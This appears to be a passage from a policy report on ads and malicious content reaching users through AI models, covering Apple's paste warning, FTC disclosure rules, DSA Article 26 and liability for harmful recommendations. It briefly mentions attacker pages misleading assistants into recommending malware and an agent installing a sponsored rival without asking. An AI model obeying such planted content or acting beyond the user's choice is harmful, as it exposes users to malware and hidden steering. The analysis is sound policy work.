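
Apple's warning about pasted commands has a "Paste Anyway" button, which Apple says is for users who are certain the command comes from a trusted source. Someone who believes a lookalike site is genuine will often be certain, and the page can tell visitors to expect the warning and click the button. Apple uses a different alert for known malware, and its instructions for that alert include a way to report a mistake but mention no way to continue.

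MacRumors reports that Apple published its explanation of the warning in June, about three months after the warning first appeared. Until then, users had less information for judging whether the message was genuine.

Objective-See, which makes free security tools for Macs, has added a similar check to its program BlockBlock, which intervenes when someone pastes a command. The program's source code is public, so other developers can adapt the method.

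Paste warnings would have missed the fake OpenClaw installer for Windows, the fake ChatGPT outage notice and the lookalike download sites, because they all offered files to download. Checks on commands or files don't help against planted phone numbers, because the harm begins with a call.

### The FTC's standard for ad labels

US law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016) explains how the agency applies this to ads. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. The FTC judges the overall impression an ad makes, and it can object to the format even if every claim about the product is true.

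The statement covers search results directly. People ordinarily expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, not payment, so failing to disclose paid results clearly is deceptive. A label is adequate if reasonable consumers recognise the ad as an ad. It also has to appear with the ad, because a disclosure on the page behind the link comes too late.

By this standard, many of the assistants in the flight experiments would probably have been deceptive, because they usually didn't disclose the sponsorship.

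In a blog post summarised in Fox Rothschild's *The FTC Enters the Chat* (2024), the FTC also told companies to separate paid from organic content in anything a generative AI system produces. The post isn't a binding rule, but it indicates how the FTC might read existing law.

In July 2026, the FTC went further and proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with comments due by July 31. The FTC presented it mainly as a response to companies that distort answers for undisclosed ideological reasons, but its wording is broader. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes a passage about steering outputs away from the objectives that users set or would reasonably expect. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* interprets this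 as covering intentional steering whatever the company's motive.

On that reading, a company that secretly instructed its assistant to favour a sponsor could be breaking the law. If an attacker's page misled the assistant, the company would not have steered it intentionally, so this part of the proposal would probably not apply.

### Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online intermediaries. Article 26, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to let each person identify four things about each ad, clearly and in real time:

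- that it is an ad
- on whose behalf the platform is showing it
- who paid, if that is someone else
- the main criteria for choosing who sees it

These details would not have exposed the attackers who hijacked advertiser accounts, because the platform would have named the company whose account and money they were using.

It isn't clear that Article 26 applies to ads in ChatGPT. Article 26 names only providers of online platforms, and the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* counts Reddit and Roblox as platforms but ChatGPT as a very large search engine. However, PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists Article 26 among the rules that apply to all three services.

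*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform. Its main evidence for the platform side is custom GPTs, which OpenAI is now phasing out. Shared conversations might support the same argument, because they also let users publish to anyone with the link.

The answer affects more than ad labels, because Article 26 also bans platforms from targeting ads through profiles based on sensitive personal data, such as health or religion. MLex's *OpenAI ads' use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's ads reached 31 European countries, the EU lawmaker Sandro Gozi asked whether existing rules could prevent targeting based on sensitive information from chats.

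Article 26 also requires platforms to let users declare that their posts are commercial. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* says auditors treat this as a disclosure rule for influencers. If the rule covered shared conversations, an honest company could mark a chat that promoted its product, but an attacker would leave the chat unmarked.

Other duties follow from the search-engine classification alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in a risk assessment and publish a repository of its ads. According to PPC Land, the repository must show each ad's content, advertiser, dates, targeting and reach until a year after the ad last runs. Researchers could search it for malicious ads, as others did with Google's archive. To study systemic risks, approved researchers will also be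 able to request internal data, possibly including data on how ChatGPT selects its sources. These duties start to apply around the end of 2026.

### When only the model receives the label

Both sets of rules assume that a person sees the label. If a software directory labels Quillpack's rival as sponsored and an assistant recommends the rival without mentioning the payment, the directory can argue that it disclosed the ad, and the assistant's operator can argue that nobody paid it.

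The FTC's standard depends on what the consumer perceives, so a label that only a model received would presumably not be adequate. This doesn't settle which company is responsible. The assistant's operator is in the best position to fix the problem because it controls what the user sees, but it can display only what the directory declares.

Article 26 fits this situation even less well. The DSA counts content as an ad only if a platform presents it in return for payment to promote it, so an affiliate article that an assistant finds in ordinary search results is not the assistant's ad. The DSA also exempts most small companies from Article 26, probably including many MCP server operators, even if they counted as platforms.

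If an agent installs the rival without asking and mentions the sponsorship in a summary afterwards, the user learns about the payment too late to choose differently. To meet the FTC's requirement that a disclosure accompany the ad, the agent would probably have to tell the user about the sponsorship before installing anything.

Labelling paid content may not be enough. Pouryousef and colleagues cite research in which people often failed to recognise ads in chatbot answers even when the answers carried a disclosure. Qiu and Mei point out that payment can also change which facts an answer emphasises, which may leave no separate item to label. They argue that paid ads should be disclosed and that manipulation by outsiders should be treated as a platform security problem.

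### Liability for a harmful recommendation

Disclosure rules mostly do not settle who should compensate someone whose assistant recommended malware. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages because its website chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own policy. An assistant that repeats a stranger's install command is further removed from the source of the error, and its operator may have warned users to check its answers.

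In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most claims over content that other people supply. A search engine that links to a harmful page can rely on this protection. It is less clear whether an assistant can, because the model writes the recommendation itself, even when the command comes from someone else's website.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and will apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim would still have to show that the assistant was defective, not just that its answer was wrong. The directive covers damage to property and the destruction of personal data, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves. Someone who lost files might therefore have a claim, but the directive might not cover passwords or savings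 stolen by an infostealer.
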